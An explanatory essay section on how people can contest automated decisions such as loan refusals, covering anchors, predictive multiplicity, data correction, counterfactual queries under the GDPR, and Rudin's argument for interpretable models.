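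*Anchors*, a method from the inventors of LIME, finds conditions under which a model nearly always makes the same decision in the neighbourhood of a case. Suppose the model refuses 95% of nearby cases with an income below 35, and the applicant believes that ten years of punctual repayments should always be enough for approval. If more than 5% of all nearby cases meet both conditions, and her rule is correct, the model must wrongly refuse somebody. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that this too reveals only an error somewhere nearby. If the rule has no exceptions and she has repaid punctually for ten years, her own refusal is also wrong, but that follows from the rule alone, without the anchor, and the lender will probably dispute the rule.

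Nearly every model makes mistakes somewhere, so a lender has little reason to reverse a particular refusal because of one nearby.

### Stronger evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that concern the person's own case. One is predictive multiplicity. Suppose the lender repeats its training process 100 times with different random choices, and 60 of the resulting models refuse the applicant while 40 approve her. One of the 40 might be

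score = 0.12 × income − 0.10 × debt − 3

which gives her 0.1 instead of −1. Either the 60 or the 40 are wrong about her, so a model produced by this process has a chance of at least about 40% of misjudging her. That is not a 40% chance that her refusal was wrong. If she is in fact a poor risk, the refusal was right and the 40 models are mistaken. But the split shows that the decision depended heavily on an arbitrary choice between models, which is a good reason to have a person look at her case. If all 100 models agree, they may still share the same error.

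Wrong data are simpler to deal with. If the lender has recorded a debt of 5 and the applicant can prove that she has none, her score rises from −1 to 0 and the lender should approve her. If her true debt is 2, the correction raises her score only to −0.4 and the refusal stands. To find out whether a correction would change the decision, she needs to see her data and try the corrected values on the model. The lender can hardly object that the model might be wrong about those values, because it relies on the same model for everyone else.

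The applicant may also have relevant evidence that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues compare this to a student accused of cheating who produces her handwritten notes and earlier drafts. They prove that a lender that makes the best possible use of additional features makes no more mistakes on average than it would without them, provided its threshold for approval is a 50% probability of repayment. A lender with a threshold of 80% deliberately refuses many people who would probably repay, and better information can increase the number of such refusals. Better information still helps this lender if mistakes are weighted by their cost. In practice, the lender has no model that includes the job contract, so the applicant has to persuade an employee that the contract makes repayment likely enough.

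Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people rights to all three kinds of evidence. The right to see one's data is secure, since the CJEU confirmed that people must be able to check its accuracy. The right to express a point of view plausibly includes submitting new evidence. Their claim that people can also demand to query the model, or to learn how equally good models would have decided, goes beyond the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. They acknowledge that meeting such demands could be expensive and expose a company's secrets, but argue that the right to contest a decision would otherwise be nearly meaningless.

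### Letting people test their own counterfactuals

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard. They ask whether information is good enough to trigger a review, not to overturn the decision. By this standard, the right counterfactual can be valuable.

The counterfactual that best helps someone contest a decision is usually useless as advice. "If you were white, you would have been offered an interview" gives an applicant nothing to work on, but it is strong evidence of discrimination. A counterfactual used to contest a decision also need not be the closest one. Suppose a candidate would have been hired if he had one more year of experience, and also if he were white. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on the second fact even if the search program rates the first change as smaller. A company that chooses which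 counterfactual to disclose can leave out the second.

Checking for discrimination can require many counterfactuals. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same qualifications. The check therefore has to cover each feature that a company is not allowed to use, and also combinations of those features.

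Recognising other errors requires knowledge that the model lacks. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts that a vegan is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual shows that his diet made the difference. The prediction is reasonable in general, because vegan diets often contain little iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause an excess of iron, so the usual reasoning does not apply to him. The counterfactual helps him only if he knows all this. Showing people their records is a simpler way to find wrong data, and Huang and Grote think counterfactuals are inefficient for this purpose because it is a matter of luck whether the one a person receives involves the faulty entry.

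They therefore propose that people choose the changes themselves and query the model a limited number of times. If the record of her debt is wrong, our applicant could start by entering the true figure. She could then change her sex or address to see whether the lender uses them. The limit protects the model from copying, but a simple model needs a very strict limit. If the toy lender returns scores, three well-chosen queries reveal both weights and the constant. Copying takes longer if it returns only decisions, but the applicant also learns less from each query.

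People may not know what to ask. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was rejected for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. He might not have suspected that the disorder affected his test results. They suggest that case workers with legal and technical knowledge help people choose their queries, much as a doctor knows which questions to ask about a headache. This help is expensive, and needing it removes much of the original appeal of counterfactuals, that they are cheap to produce and easy to understand.

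### The case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that people should not need post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time. She also disputed that interpretable models are less accurate, finding that they often do about as well on tables of meaningful features. In one of her examples, three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use.

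Rudin proposed that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require companies that sell opaque models to report how accurate interpretable ones are on the same task. EU law requires neither. But complexity does not excuse a company from explaining its decisions, so a company that cannot explain its model intelligibly has a legal reason to choose a simpler model.

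Critics reply that simple models are much less accurate on raw images and text. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with typical parts of training images, though other researchers doubt that people understand these comparisons correctly.

Another reply is that an interpretable model isn't enough to establish whether a decision was right. The toy lender's model is already interpretable, and an applicant who knows the formula can work out every counterfactual herself. But she can't learn from the formula what debt the lender has on file, whether an equally accurate model would have approved her, or whether her new job should count. Rudin herself argues that where many models are equally accurate, some of them are probably simple. There may well be several such simple models, and like opaque models, they can produce different decisions for the same applicant.

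People may also miss a model's mistakes even when they can see how it works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who saw a simple model's weights predicted its output better than those who saw no weights. But they were no better at judging when to follow it and worse at correcting its large errors on unusual apartments, possibly because the extra information distracted them.
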